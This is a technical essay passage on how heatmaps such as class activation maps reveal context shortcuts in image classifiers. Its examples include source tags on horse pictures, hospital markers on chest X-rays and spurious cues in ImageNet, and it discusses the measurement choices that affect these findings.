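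Much of the pattern probably comes from how the linear classifiers learn. Many scenes have walls, so wall features do little to distinguish dining rooms and get little weight. The features themselves may also contribute. ImageNet has classes for vases, plates and bathtubs but none for floors or ceilings, so the network got more training in detecting objects like vases than surfaces like floors.

Zhou and colleagues don't define what the overlap figures are percentages of. They can't be percentages of all bathrooms, because the figure for sinks is 84% but only 77% of the bathrooms contain a sink. Similarly, the figure for countertops is 80%, but at most 56% of the bathrooms contain one, or countertops would be on the list of frequent objects. The figures may be percentages of the images that contain the object, or of the images that the classifier assigned to the scene. If they are percentages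 of the images that contain the object, a sink lies under the highlighted region in about 65% of all bathrooms (0.77 × 0.84).

The paper also doesn't give the threshold for this experiment or the amount of overlap that counts. Walls are missing from the list even though every bathroom picture contains one, so they must have counted as overlapping in no more than 54% of the pictures, the figure for towels. Sinks and towels usually have wall around them, so if one shared pixel had been enough, walls would probably have been near the top of the list.

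The experiment provides limited evidence about shortcuts. Zhou and colleagues did not set aside any test images, so the lists may partly describe pictures that the linear classifiers had memorised. They also did not test whether removing an object lowered the score. Most importantly, furniture is legitimate evidence of the type of room, so even a flawless count could not have exposed a shortcut. The same count could reveal one if the label were "fork" and tables kept appearing under the highlighted region.

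### The steps of a count

The general procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a set of images, preferably ones that played no part in training, and compute the map for the class of interest on each.
2. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and keep the pixels above a stated threshold, for example 20% of the map's maximum. These pixels form the highlighted region $H$.
3. For each object $o$ in the image, obtain a mask $A_o$, the set of pixels that the object covers. Masks come from human annotators or from a segmentation network, which assigns an object name to each pixel.
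4. Apply an overlap rule. The loosest rule requires one pixel that belongs to both $A_o$ and $H$. A stricter one might require half of the object to lie inside $H$.
5. For each object name, divide the number of images with an overlap by the number of images considered. The result is the overlap frequency.

The choices at each step can change the ranking. A lower threshold enlarges the highlighted region and includes more wall. Dividing an object's count by the total number of images pushes rare objects down the list, while dividing by the number of images that contain the object can put an object that appears in three out of a thousand images at the top.

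With a loose overlap rule, large and common objects win almost automatically. Take an invented example in which, over a set of fork photographs, a table covers 25% of the image area and 60% of the highlighted area, and a wall covers 40% of the image area and 20% of the highlighted area. Both touch the highlighted region in nearly every image, so both have an overlap frequency close to 100%. Dividing an object's share of the highlighted area by its share of the image area separates them:

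$$r_o=\frac{|A_o\cap H|\,/\,|H|}{|A_o|\,/\,|I|},\qquad r_{\text{table}}=\frac{0.60}{0.25}=2.4,\qquad r_{\text{wall}}=\frac{0.20}{0.40}=0.5.$$

Here $|I|$ is the number of pixels in the image. If the highlighted region fell on the image at random, every object would score about 1 on average. The table receives more than twice the highlighting expected from its size, and the wall receives half the expected amount.

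This correction biases the scores towards small objects that stand next to highlighted ones. Suppose the highlighted region covers 20% of the image, and a vase that covers 1% stands on the brightest part of the table. The whole vase is highlighted, so it makes up 5% of the highlighted area and scores 5, about twice as much as the table, even if the network has no unit that responds to vases. On a 14 by 14 grid, 1% of the image is only about two positions, so the map can hardly separate the vase from the table beneath it. The same bias may have raised the scores of plates, vases and flowers in the dining-room list, since they typically stand on tables.

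Random placement is also an unrealistic baseline, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. *Semantic-Aware Scene Recognition* (2019) describes the CAMs of an ordinary scene classifier as clearly biased towards the centre of the image, so any object that is usually there will score above 1. A fairer baseline would lay each map over the objects of a different image from the same class and recompute the scores. If the table scored 2.4 with its own maps and 2.2 with maps from other images, most of its score would reflect where tables usually are.

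### Adding up heatmap values

Thresholds discard information, since a pixel just above the threshold counts as much as the brightest one. Several measures therefore add up the heatmap's values instead. *Lost in Context* (2024) divides the sum over the object's pixels by the sum over the whole image, which gives the share of the heatmap that falls on the object rather than on context. This measure doesn't correct for area, so if the heatmap has the same value everywhere, a wall that covers 80% of the image gets 80%.

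Lapuschkin and colleagues used a measure that does correct for area, the heatmap's mean over the object's pixels divided by its mean over the whole frame. They applied it to a network that plays the video game *Breakout*, to track how much of the heatmap fell on the ball and the paddle during training. Replacing the heatmap with ones inside the highlighted region and zeros outside turns their measure into the ratio $r_o$ above.

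A related measure, from *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015), compares the mean value outside a box around the target object with the mean value inside it:

$$\mu=\frac{\text{mean outside the box}}{\text{mean inside the box}}.$$

A high $\mu$ suggests that the classifier uses a lot of context. Boxes are easier to obtain than outlines but less exact. For example, the box around a slim aeroplane photographed at an angle during take-off contains a lot of sky, which then counts as aeroplane.

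A few extreme pixels can dominate a sum, a problem that thresholds avoid. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) tested several heatmap methods on a ResNet-50 by the share of each heatmap's total score that fell inside a box around the object. Plain gradient maps came out best because of such pixels. The paper therefore ranks the pixels and, for a box containing $n$ pixels, counts how many of the $n$ highest-scoring ones lie inside. CAMs are coarse and smooth, so extreme pixels are probably less of a problem for them than for gradient maps.

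### Tokyo and Pittsburgh

Few image collections have outlines for every object. In *Deep Visual City Recognition Visualization*, Shi, Khademi and van Gemert (2019) used a segmentation network to produce them. They trained four classifiers to distinguish street photographs of Tokyo from those of Pittsburgh, using 76,000 images of each city. Each classifier was right on more than 98% of images. The images are labelled only by city, so the task doesn't indicate in advance which objects should matter.

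They computed a Grad-CAM map for each test image and kept the pixels above a threshold. A segmentation network with a vocabulary of 150 object names then labelled the pixels. For each object and each city, they divided the number of highlighted pixels by the number of all pixels that show the object:

$$R_o=\frac{\sum_i |A_{o,i}\cap H_i|}{\sum_i |A_{o,i}|},$$

where $i$ runs over the images of the city. In the invented example, with a highlighted region that covers 20% of the image, this gives 48% for the table and 10% for the wall, so a large object gains no advantage from its size. Skyscrapers and ground stood out in Pittsburgh, signboards and fences in Tokyo.

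The ratio depends on how much of the image a network's maps highlight overall, so doubling the highlighted area everywhere would double $R_o$ for every object. Shi and colleagues found that two deeper networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, had higher values than two shallow ones for every object in the Tokyo images, and they took this as a sign that the deeper networks had learned more meaningful features. But they observed that ResNet-18 highlights wider regions, which could raise all its values without any difference in what it had learned. Dividing $R_o$ by the highlighted share of the image would remove this effect and give $r_o$ again.

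They also measured how much the maps of different networks differ for the same image. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference per pixel was between 0.41 and 0.45 for most pairs of architectures, and between 0.23 and 0.27 for two copies of the same architecture trained from different random starting weights. A count of the objects under one network's highlighted regions may therefore not hold for another network, even though the networks give almost the same answers.

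### Sorting maps without naming objects

Lapuschkin and colleagues developed a method that needs no object names. A program groups similar heatmaps, and a person then looks at a few examples from each group. The team applied the method to two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC, a convolutional network and a Fisher vector classifier. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that describes small patches of an image with hand-made features, summarises the statistics of these features and computes a weighted sum.

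The heatmaps come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards through the classifier. At each step, LRP divides a unit's share of the score among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed, until every pixel has a share. The shares add up to the score, as they do in a CAM, but a CAM stops at the last grid.

Lapuschkin and colleagues shrank each map to 20 by 20 values and linked it to the maps most similar to it. A matrix built from these links has one eigenvalue of zero for every completely separate group of maps. With real images the groups are never completely separate, so they looked for a few eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump. For the horse images and the Fisher vector classifier, they found four groups. The maps were bright over the horse and rider in one group, over hurdles and other show-jumping equipment in another, and in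 the remaining two over a source tag, a line of text naming where the picture came from.

About a fifth of the horse images in PASCAL VOC carry this tag, and nobody had noticed in years of using the benchmark. The problem was not visible in test scores either, as the Fisher vector classifier scored 80.5% on horses and the convolutional network 81.6%. To check what the maps suggested, Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the tag out of a horse picture, and the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the same classifier labelled it "horse". Removing the tag left the convolutional network's output practically unchanged.

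For almost every boat picture, the Fisher vector classifier's map was bright over the water in the lower part of the image, and the boats often counted as evidence against the class because they hid the water. The classifier labelled a picture of a shipwreck on land "aeroplane", while for the convolutional network the outline of the wreck still counted as evidence for "boat".

The convolutional network also relied on the padding in aeroplane pictures, a shortcut that Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when inspecting maps by hand. The network accepts only square images, so they had padded oblong pictures by repeating the pixels at the border. In aeroplane pictures this usually produced smooth blue strips, and one group of maps was bright over the strips. When they made the pictures square in other ways, the score for "aeroplane" fell, most of all when they filled the strips with random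 noise.

The grouped maps also suggest that only one of the two classifiers relies on hurdles to recognise horses, although both recognised horses more often in pictures with hurdles. The maps were bright over the hurdles only for the Fisher vector classifier. For the convolutional network, they were bright over the horse in mid-jump and the rider's knees. Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that the hurdles are not why this network classifies these pictures as horses, but they did not test this by removing the hurdles.

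Grouping treats two maps as alike when they are bright in the same place, whatever object is there. Counting objects avoids this weakness. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) points out that a watermark that changes position from image to image would end up in several groups. The horse results show a mild form of this, because the two source-tag groups differ only in whether the picture is upright or oblong. If a cue's position varied more, the groups might become too small to notice.

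### From one named segment to a table of them

Hinns and Martens therefore average heatmap values over named segments of the image. They build on *Global Saliency* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2019), which did this for a single segment, the ink that doctors draw on skin to mark where to take a biopsy. Pfau, Young and colleagues used a segmentation network to find the ink in a collection of 12,563 photographs of skin lesions, then averaged heatmap values over the inked area. They made the heatmaps with Grad-CAM and a gradient method that works on single pixels.

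Ink appeared in 58% of the melanoma photographs, 48% of the ordinary mole photographs and about three quarters of the photographs in some other classes. Pfau and colleagues trained one network on these data and another on a selection with the same share of ink in every class. The averages on ink varied more between classes for the network trained on unbalanced data, but the difference was not statistically significant. They got clearer evidence by replacing everything except the ink with a uniform colour. The predictions of the network trained on unbalanced data stayed the same for 52% of the images, while those of the network trained on balanced data changed to "Other", a class for rarer diagnoses, for 79%.

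In the class averages, the network trained on unbalanced data seemed to treat ink as evidence for melanoma and for seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, although ink was less common in these two classes than in most others. For the remaining classes, accuracy fell as the heatmap put more weight on the ink, as expected if ink pushed the network towards the wrong diagnosis. Pfau and colleagues suspect that ink misled the network because it resembles dark pigment. If they are right, someone who only counted how often ink occurs with each label would have looked for the problem in the wrong classes.

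An average on its own is hard to interpret. Hinns and Martens note that a value of 15 for ink means nothing until one compares it with the value for the lesion, or with another network. Their Segment Attribution Tables provide the comparison by including many segments at once. For a segment $s$ that covers the set of pixels $M_s$, the entry is the heatmap's mean value over those pixels,

$$a_s=\frac{\sum_{p\in M_s}h(p)}{|M_s|},$$

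where $h(p)$ is the heatmap's value at pixel $p$ and $|M_s|$ is the number of pixels in the segment. They then drop the sign and rank the segments within each image, with rank 1 for the largest value. Ranks make images comparable even when one heatmap has much larger values than another.

Dropping the sign makes a segment that counts strongly against the class rank as high as one that counts equally strongly for it. In a table for the Fisher vector classifier, the boats could rank near the top for "boat" even if they counted against the class, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the classifier recognizes the class by the boats themselves.

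Hinns and Martens offer two ways to average the tables of many images. Relative aggregation averages a segment's value over only the images that contain it, while absolute aggregation averages over all images and counts the value as zero where the segment is missing. Suppose a watermark appears in 5 of 100 images with a mean value of 0.02. Its relative average is 0.02 and its absolute average is 0.001, so a rare shortcut can rank first by relative average and near the bottom by absolute average. The absolute average also tends to be higher for segments that the segmentation network detects reliably.

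Hinns and Martens tried the tables on a collection of photographs of six actions. In the training images, each action has a typical setting: people climb on rock walls, dive underwater and fish at the water's surface. The test images show the same actions in other places. The researchers trained one small network on the training images alone. For a second, they added some of the test images and also cropped and flipped pictures at random. They then made tables for climbing, diving and fishing for both networks. The person ranked first in only one of the six tables, even though a person performs each action. In the second network, the person gained importance for all three actions, while rock, water and sea generally lost some. This change is consistent with the tables tracking the shortcut, but the cropping and flipping may also have contributed to it.

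Their other experiment controlled the shortcut more tightly. They trained networks to tell horses from zebras and put a watermark in a random corner of some zebra pictures, varying the share of marked zebras from network to network. They then computed tables on test images that all carried a watermark. Since every network saw the same test images, a rise in the watermark's rank cannot be due to how conspicuous it is.

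The watermark stood out clearly once 15% of the zebra pictures carried it. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until about 25%, where it differed by 3.6 percentage points between marked and unmarked test images. Beyond that, the watermark's average rank improved only from about 2.3 to 1.5, while the difference in accuracy grew to 50 points. At that point, the network classified every marked picture as a zebra and every unmarked one as a horse. In the intermediate networks, the zebra's eyes also kept a high rank, so these networks had learned something about the animal as well as the shortcut.

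Hinns and Martens conclude that the tables can reveal a shortcut before accuracy does, and their results support this. But accuracy changes only when the classifier's answers change. Comparing each picture's class scores with and without its watermark would have been a more sensitive test, and it might have revealed the shortcut as early as the tables did.

### What the list of names leaves out

The watermark experiment depended on the researchers naming the watermark themselves. Hinns and Martens had asked ChatGPT for twelve segments likely to be typical of the animals, edited the list, and then replaced "neck" with "watermark". The result shows that a table can confirm and measure a suspicion, but not that someone without the suspicion would have found the watermark. The same limit applies to Pfau and colleagues' result with ink. Hinns and Martens acknowledge that choosing the segments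 takes expertise, and that wrong labels, missed objects or segments of the wrong size make the tables less useful. For instance, a table with a single segment for the whole zebra could not show that the eyes matter more than the hooves.

The watermark result also doesn't carry over directly to class activation maps. The tables can be built from any heatmap, but Hinns and Martens used a variant of LRP for the watermarks and deep Taylor decomposition, a related pixel-level method, for a demonstration on ImageNet. CAMs are coarse, so averaging one over a thin line of text would also measure the grass or sky around it. The signal might then appear later or not at all.

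A segmentation network with a fixed vocabulary avoids the need to guess, but it makes its own errors. *Semantic-Aware Scene Recognition* added up CAM values for each kind of object over MIT Indoor 67, a collection of indoor scenes. Its chart includes "road", "bus" and "land". Some of these may be real, such as a street seen through a window, but others are probably mistakes. The paper also shows a sports court whose floor the segmentation network labelled as water, and an office where it missed the computer. Errors like these would make a count suggest that the classifier uses water and hide its use of computers.

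Some cues, such as the blue strips in the aeroplane pictures, have no object name. The city photographs may contain others, because the Tokyo and Pittsburgh images came from separate collections, and any difference in camera or image processing would help a network tell them apart. Counting objects would attribute such a cue to whatever the highlighted region covered, perhaps sky or road.

A recent approach takes the names from the images themselves. *SPELUNKA* (2026), a method for finding unexpected associations in models that link images and text, has one model write a caption for every image. A language model then extracts the things mentioned, which can be objects ("smartphone"), descriptions ("flat-screen") or settings ("brick wall"). A large table records which terms each image's caption mentions. Because the vocabulary is open, it can include terms that nobody would have put on a list.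 But the table doesn't record where things are in the image, so counting overlaps would still require a segmentation network to locate each term. Captions also tend to cover what people find worth mentioning, so they may omit a small source tag in the corner of a horse picture.

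## Context cues that maps have exposed in trained classifiers

Hospitals deliberately add marks to X-rays that are similar to the accidental source tag in the horse pictures. Technicians place a small metal token in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side, and the tokens differ between hospitals. Some hospitals also see far more cases of a given disease than others, so a classifier can use the token to infer the hospital and help predict the disease.

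### Hospital markers on chest X-rays

The best-known example is a pneumonia classifier from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a convolutional network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). According to the labels, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without, which ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect classifier.

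| New X-rays used for the test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana, not used in training | 0.815 |
| Mount Sinai and NIH together, ranked only by hospital | 0.861 |

The last row is for a rule that ignores the image and gives every Mount Sinai patient a higher score than every NIH patient. On the combined test, this rule does better than the network does within either hospital. Most pairs of a sick and a healthy patient in that test include one patient from each hospital, so recognising the hospital is enough to rank them correctly. In Indiana, the network did about as well as within Mount Sinai but could no longer raise its score by recognising the hospital, so the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 doesn't mean that it was worse at finding pneumonia there.

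The maps in this study came from a network that Zech and colleagues had trained to identify the hospital, separate from their pneumonia network. It was right for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays. They computed class activation maps for 100 of these and found that, on average, 36 of the 49 grid positions were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. To see which positions mattered most, they subtracted the maps for the other hospitals, and the metal token then stood out. The maps show only that the token reveals the hospital, not whether the pneumonia network used it. Geirhos and colleagues, however, retell the case as if a single network had detected pneumonia and learned to recognise the token.

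An experiment without maps showed that pneumonia networks use the hospital an X-ray came from as a cue. Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on X-rays from the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia, but the rise at the two hospitals is large and has no other obvious explanation.

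DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, took their maps from the COVID-19 classifier they suspected of using shortcuts. They had rebuilt a type of classifier that several groups published early in the pandemic. Those groups had taken their positive X-rays from one source and their negative ones from another, so any systematic difference between the sources predicted the label. DeGrave and colleagues did the same, with 408 positive images from an online collection, many of them cropped from scientific articles, and 112,120 negative images from NIH. The network did well on new X-rays from these sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region in Spain.

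The heatmaps came from Expected Gradients, a pixel-level method that compares an image with a set of reference images, in this case X-rays without COVID-19. Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs, where a radiologist would look for the disease. Many also highlighted the side markers, arrows drawn on the published images, the edges of the picture or the shoulders.

DeGrave and colleagues then tested two of these cues by editing X-rays. They swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, and the network's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the odds for the positive image as much, and only four raised the odds for the negative image as much. In another negative X-ray, they moved the shoulders into the top corners,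 where shoulders tend to be in the positive images, and the odds rose by a factor of about 700. These results are strong evidence that the network relied on the markers and the shoulders, at least in these images.

The maps also revealed a possible shortcut that a test in a new hospital could not. DeGrave and colleagues found the same difference in the patients' position in the Spanish data, so a network could use it and still do well there. The half of the performance that remained in Spain may therefore also depend partly on shortcuts.

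Coarse maps can miss this kind of cue. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* compares Grad-CAM with a finer gradient method on another COVID-19 classifier. The Grad-CAM maps consistently highlighted medically relevant regions, mostly the lower lungs and the edges of the heart. The finer maps also highlighted heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and written annotations. Without a test that removes the wires, it is unclear which method better shows what the classifier relies on, but a reviewer who saw only the Grad-CAM maps would have had little reason to run that test.

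### Doctors and nurses

People often cite an example from the Grad-CAM paper as proof that maps can uncover bias. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each word from an image search engine. It did well on other images from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy in a later test. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network had labelled several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. The researchers then checked the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women.

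They added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of images per class the same, and trained the network again. The retrained network reached 90% accuracy on a more balanced test set, and its published maps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves. The improvement supports their diagnosis, but the paper doesn't make clear whether the 82% and the 90% come from the same test images. It also shows only a few maps and gives no count of how often either network's maps highlighted a face.

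In *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, Tong and Kagal (2020) collected images of doctors and nurses and trained five networks on different mixes of men and women. For each network, they inspected 200 Grad-CAM maps and counted those whose highlighted region covered the face, head, hair or gender-specific headwear.

| Training images | Male doctors | Female doctors | Male nurses | Female nurses | Maps on face or hair |
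|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All doctors male, all nurses female | 81.0% | 62.8% | 57.0% | 77.5% | 38 of 200 |
| Equal numbers of men and women | 79.4% | 82.2% | 77.3% | 72.1% | 32 of 200 |

The first four columns of figures give each group's accuracy. The network trained on male doctors and female nurses was about 19 percentage points more accurate on people who fit that pattern than on people who did not. The balanced network was only 4 points less accurate on people who fit it. Yet the number of maps that highlighted faces or hair barely differed between the two networks. Someone who had only the balanced network would have found 32 such maps and could easily have concluded that it was biased.

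The maps were more informative when Tong and Kagal also considered whether the predictions were correct. When the map highlighted a face or hair, the biased network was wrong in 19 of 38 cases and the balanced one in 7 of 32. For female doctors, the biased network was wrong in 7 of 8 such cases. However, calculating these rates requires each person's correct label and gender, and anyone who has these can compare the groups' accuracy directly. Tong and Kagal found that their map-based measures generally did worse than this comparison when only one attribute was in question. They see more promise in the maps when several attributes may affect the predictions at once.

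### Lists of cues for ImageNet

In the hospital and nurse examples, a person noticed something odd and followed it up, which is hard to do for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) made the search more systematic by inspecting single units of a network instead of whole class maps. A single unit's map is its feature map, which corresponds to one term in the sum that makes up a CAM. They used a network trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to the image, because the units of such robust networks tend to respond to patterns that people can recognise.

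For each class, they ranked the units by their average contribution to the class score. In the notation used for CAMs, this is

$$I_k^c=w_k^c\,\bar F_k,$$

where $\bar F_k$ is the average pooled response of unit $k$ over the training images that the network assigns to class $c$. They kept the top five units per class and showed crowd workers the five images to which each unit responded most strongly, with the unit's heatmap. Five workers then voted on whether the highlighted pattern was part of the object, a separate object or background. If a majority chose one of the last two, the unit counted as spurious for that class.

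Heatmaps were sometimes ambiguous. In one example, the bright region covered both a cougar and some wires. Singla and Feizi therefore also showed the workers versions of the images that a program had altered to increase the unit's response. The altered cougar image made it clear that the unit responded to the wires.

Singla and Feizi examined five units for each of 232 classes, or 1,160 class-unit pairs. The workers judged 160 of these pairs, in 93 classes, to be spurious. "Band aid", for example, had a unit that responded to fingers. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the search to all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious pairs out of 5,000. In 357 classes at least one of the five units was spurious, and in 15 classes all five were. A unit that seems to respond to mountains counted as spurious for "alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot",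 but as a proper feature of "valley" and "volcano".

They also checked whether a label based on a few images applied to others. New workers compared the unit's heatmaps on 15 images per pair and found the same pattern for 96% of proper features but only 87% of spurious ones. So about one in eight of the listed cues may be less uniform than its label suggests.

The lists come from a robust network, unlike most classifiers in use. To test whether ordinary networks respond to the same cues, Singla and Feizi added noise to the highlighted regions. For "drake", a male duck, noise on any of the spurious regions reduced the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 by more than 40%, while noise on the duck's own features reduced it by less than 5%. Across four standard networks, however, noise on spurious and proper regions reduced accuracy by about the same amount overall. Singla and Feizi conclude that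 the networks don't distinguish between the two kinds of feature.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, draw a more cautious conclusion from the same result. They consider a cue harmful only if it triggers the label when the object is absent. Adding noise to a picture of a duck cannot show that water alone would trigger the label. They also criticise tests that cut out the object, because the hole still shows its shape, and a box large enough to hide the shape also covers much of the background. *Hard ImageNet*, a related collection that has human-drawn outlines for 15 classes with strong spurious cues, uses such tests.

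Their own search uses combinations of units. For every training image of a class, they list how much each unit contributes to the class score. They then apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which these lists differ most from one image to the next. If some hummingbird pictures contain a bird feeder and others don't, one direction may separate the two groups. The class score becomes a sum over directions,

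$$S_c(x)=\text{constant}+\sum_l \alpha_l^c(x),$$

where $\alpha_l^c(x)$ is the contribution of direction $l$ for the image $x$.

For each direction, a program starts from a plain grey image and changes it to maximize the contribution. A person then looks at this generated image, the five training images with the largest contributions, and Grad-CAM maps computed for the direction instead of the class. The direction counts as spurious if the generated image and the training images all show the same foreign object and the maps mostly avoid the class object. The person needed about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

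To confirm these features, Neuhaus and colleagues searched a collection of 9 million photographs for images that showed the cue but not the object. They found photographs of bird feeders that four ImageNet networks all labelled "hummingbird", graffiti labelled "freight car" and plants labelled "koala". Two photographs showed bees on a feeder, and the networks still labelled them "hummingbird", although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. No one had edited these photographs, so damage from a grey box or noise cannot explain the errors. But the researchers kept only photographs that all four networks got wrong, so the results show that a feeder can be enough to produce the label "hummingbird" but not how often this happens.

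They also removed the positive contributions of the spurious directions from the class scores, without retraining the network. They measured the effect by how well the class probability separated real examples of 100 classes from pictures that showed only the cue. For their robust network, the AUC rose from 0.630 to 0.763, while accuracy on ImageNet fell by 0.6 percentage points. Some of that lost accuracy had come from pictures in which the object was not visible, such as many of the cropped test images for "puck".

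Training on more varied labels reduces the problem but does not remove it. Some of the cues, such as bird feeders, have their own classes in a larger version of ImageNet. One large network scored 0.803 on the separation task when trained on the standard ImageNet and 0.910 when trained on the larger version first. But flags still strongly triggered the "flagpole" class, and shopfronts still strongly triggered "bookshop".

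*Corner Cases* (2025) connects these cues to the way people compose photographs. ImageNet pictures tend to show large objects in the middle, and the paper finds that background cues tend to be stronger when the object is small. This is plausible for a puck, which takes up a few pixels on a large sheet of ice. A puck is also a hard case for a CAM, since it may be smaller than one position in the CAM's grid.

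### Newer models and pictures of crops

Recent work has extended the search to chatbots that accept images, but without using maps. *SpurLens* (2025) had GPT-4 suggest 32 possible cues for each of 100 ImageNet classes and measured how much better a model recognised the object when a cue was present. For the tench, a fish that often appears in anglers' photographs, the strongest cue was a fishing rod for one model (a gap of 18 percentage points) and reeds for another (22 points).

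These figures probably exaggerate the effect, because they are the largest of 32 gaps and each gap rests on groups of only 50 images. If a model recognised 90% of the fish whatever else was in the picture, the largest of 32 independent gaps would still average about 12 points. The results are therefore more useful for identifying possible shortcuts than for measuring their effects.

In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (November 2026), Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi also looked inside the network, but they examined which visual properties hidden units respond to instead of where a class map is bright. They used five collections of agricultural photographs and four kinds of convolutional network. They cut patches from the corners and centre of each photograph and measured properties such as edges and texture. A program then searched for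 logical descriptions that fit the patches a unit responded to strongly but not those it responded to weakly.

Tests on new images confirmed 27% of the 48,013 links between a unit and a property. The rate was 40% in the middle layers and 12% in the deep layers, which CAMs use. Cassava had the lowest rate, at 19%, even though earlier tests had found that networks could classify cassava photographs particularly well from patches of background. Sugarcane, for which the networks depended moderately on background, had the highest rate, at 41%. A network can thus depend heavily on context without having many units whose response fits a simple description. The study does not test whether any confirmed property affects the predicted label.

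### Rails and water in object outlines

Other evidence comes from researchers who were not looking for shortcuts. Outlining every object by hand takes a lot of work, so they train a classifier on image labels alone and use its maps to outline the objects. This works well for many classes, but outlines of trains tend to include the rails, and outlines of ducks the water.

The proof by Choe and colleagues about ducks and ponds explains why a better threshold cannot fix this. In symbols, a threshold for the label $Y$ works only if every patch $o$ of the object scores higher than every patch $b$ of the background:

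$$\min_{o\,\in\,\text{object}} p(Y\mid o)\;>\;\max_{b\,\in\,\text{background}} p(Y\mid b).$$

In a hypothetical map, the front of a locomotive might score 0.95 for "train", the rails 0.9, and the plain side of a carriage 0.6 because it resembles a bus or container. No threshold would isolate the whole train, because the rails score higher than the side of the carriage. A threshold of 0.5 keeps the whole train and the rails, 0.7 removes the side of the carriage but keeps the rails, and 0.92 leaves only the front of the locomotive.

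To leave out the rails, the program needs information that the labels don't contain. A person could provide it by marking the units that respond to rails, much as crowd workers did for Salient ImageNet. The outline would then improve, but the classifier would still use the rails.

These errors are useful evidence because the researchers wanted clean outlines and had no reason to pick out pictures with bright rails. The researchers also test their methods on whole benchmarks with human-drawn boxes or outlines, but the usual scores do not separate the causes of failure. A box that contains only a dog's head counts as an error just like a box that contains a train and its rails, so the error rate cannot be used to count context cues. As with any map, bright rails do not prove that the classifier relies on them.

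### How representative the successes are

Most of these examples became known because the map showed something striking. When a map highlights the expected object, such as the lungs or a bird, the researcher has little to publish, even if the classifier relies on a shortcut that the map doesn't show. Nobody has counted such cases, so there is no published estimate of how often maps reveal the shortcuts that classifiers use.

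A few misses are known because someone later found the cue another way. The Salient ImageNet search did not list the bird feeder for "hummingbird", the graffiti for "freight car" or the plants for "koala". Neuhaus and colleagues showed that all three affected the network used in that search. For "hummingbird", they found that the five units with the largest average contributions responded to similar groups of pictures, so the workers never saw a unit for the feeder. Their own method starts from the differences between pictures, which is how it found a cue fully visible in only 15% of the training images.

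Zech and colleagues also describe a network that could tell perfectly whether an X-ray came from Mount Sinai's wards or its emergency department, where pneumonia was less common. The two used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with light and dark reversed. The researchers discovered this only by looking through the X-rays themselves. Reversed brightness affects the whole picture, so a heatmap has no particular place to highlight. Singla and Feizi likewise warn that their method may miss cues without a location, such as a person's gender.

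The two ImageNet lists cannot fill the gap either. One has 630 entries and the other 322, but they come from different networks and use different standards for what counts as spurious. Each network has 2,048 units in its last layer, yet people saw only five units per class in one search and ten directions in the other. A class on neither list may still have a shortcut among the candidates that nobody looked at.

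## Why a highlighted region may not be what drives the prediction

Someone who sees a bright table on the map for "fork" usually assumes that the values over the table describe the table. If they don't, the viewer can blame the context when the classifier relies on the object (a false alarm) or overlook context that the classifier does rely on (a missed shortcut).

### How information reaches a position from elsewhere

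A unit's response at one position depends on a part of the image called its receptive field. In a convolutional network, this field grows from layer to layer. A filter 3 pixels wide covers 3 pixels, and a filter of the same width in the next layer combines three neighbouring responses, so it covers 5. The growth speeds up when the network shrinks its grid, because neighbouring positions then lie further apart in the image. If $r$ is the width of the receptive field before a layer, $k$ the width of the layer's filters, and $s$ the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions, the new width is

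$$r_{\text{new}}=r+(k-1)\,s.$$

VGG16, an older network, has 13 convolutional layers with 3×3 filters and halves its grid four times before the last three of these layers. Neighbouring positions in the last convolutional layer are 16 pixels apart, but each has a receptive field 196 pixels wide. The whole image is only 224 pixels wide, so a position over the table can easily respond to the fork.

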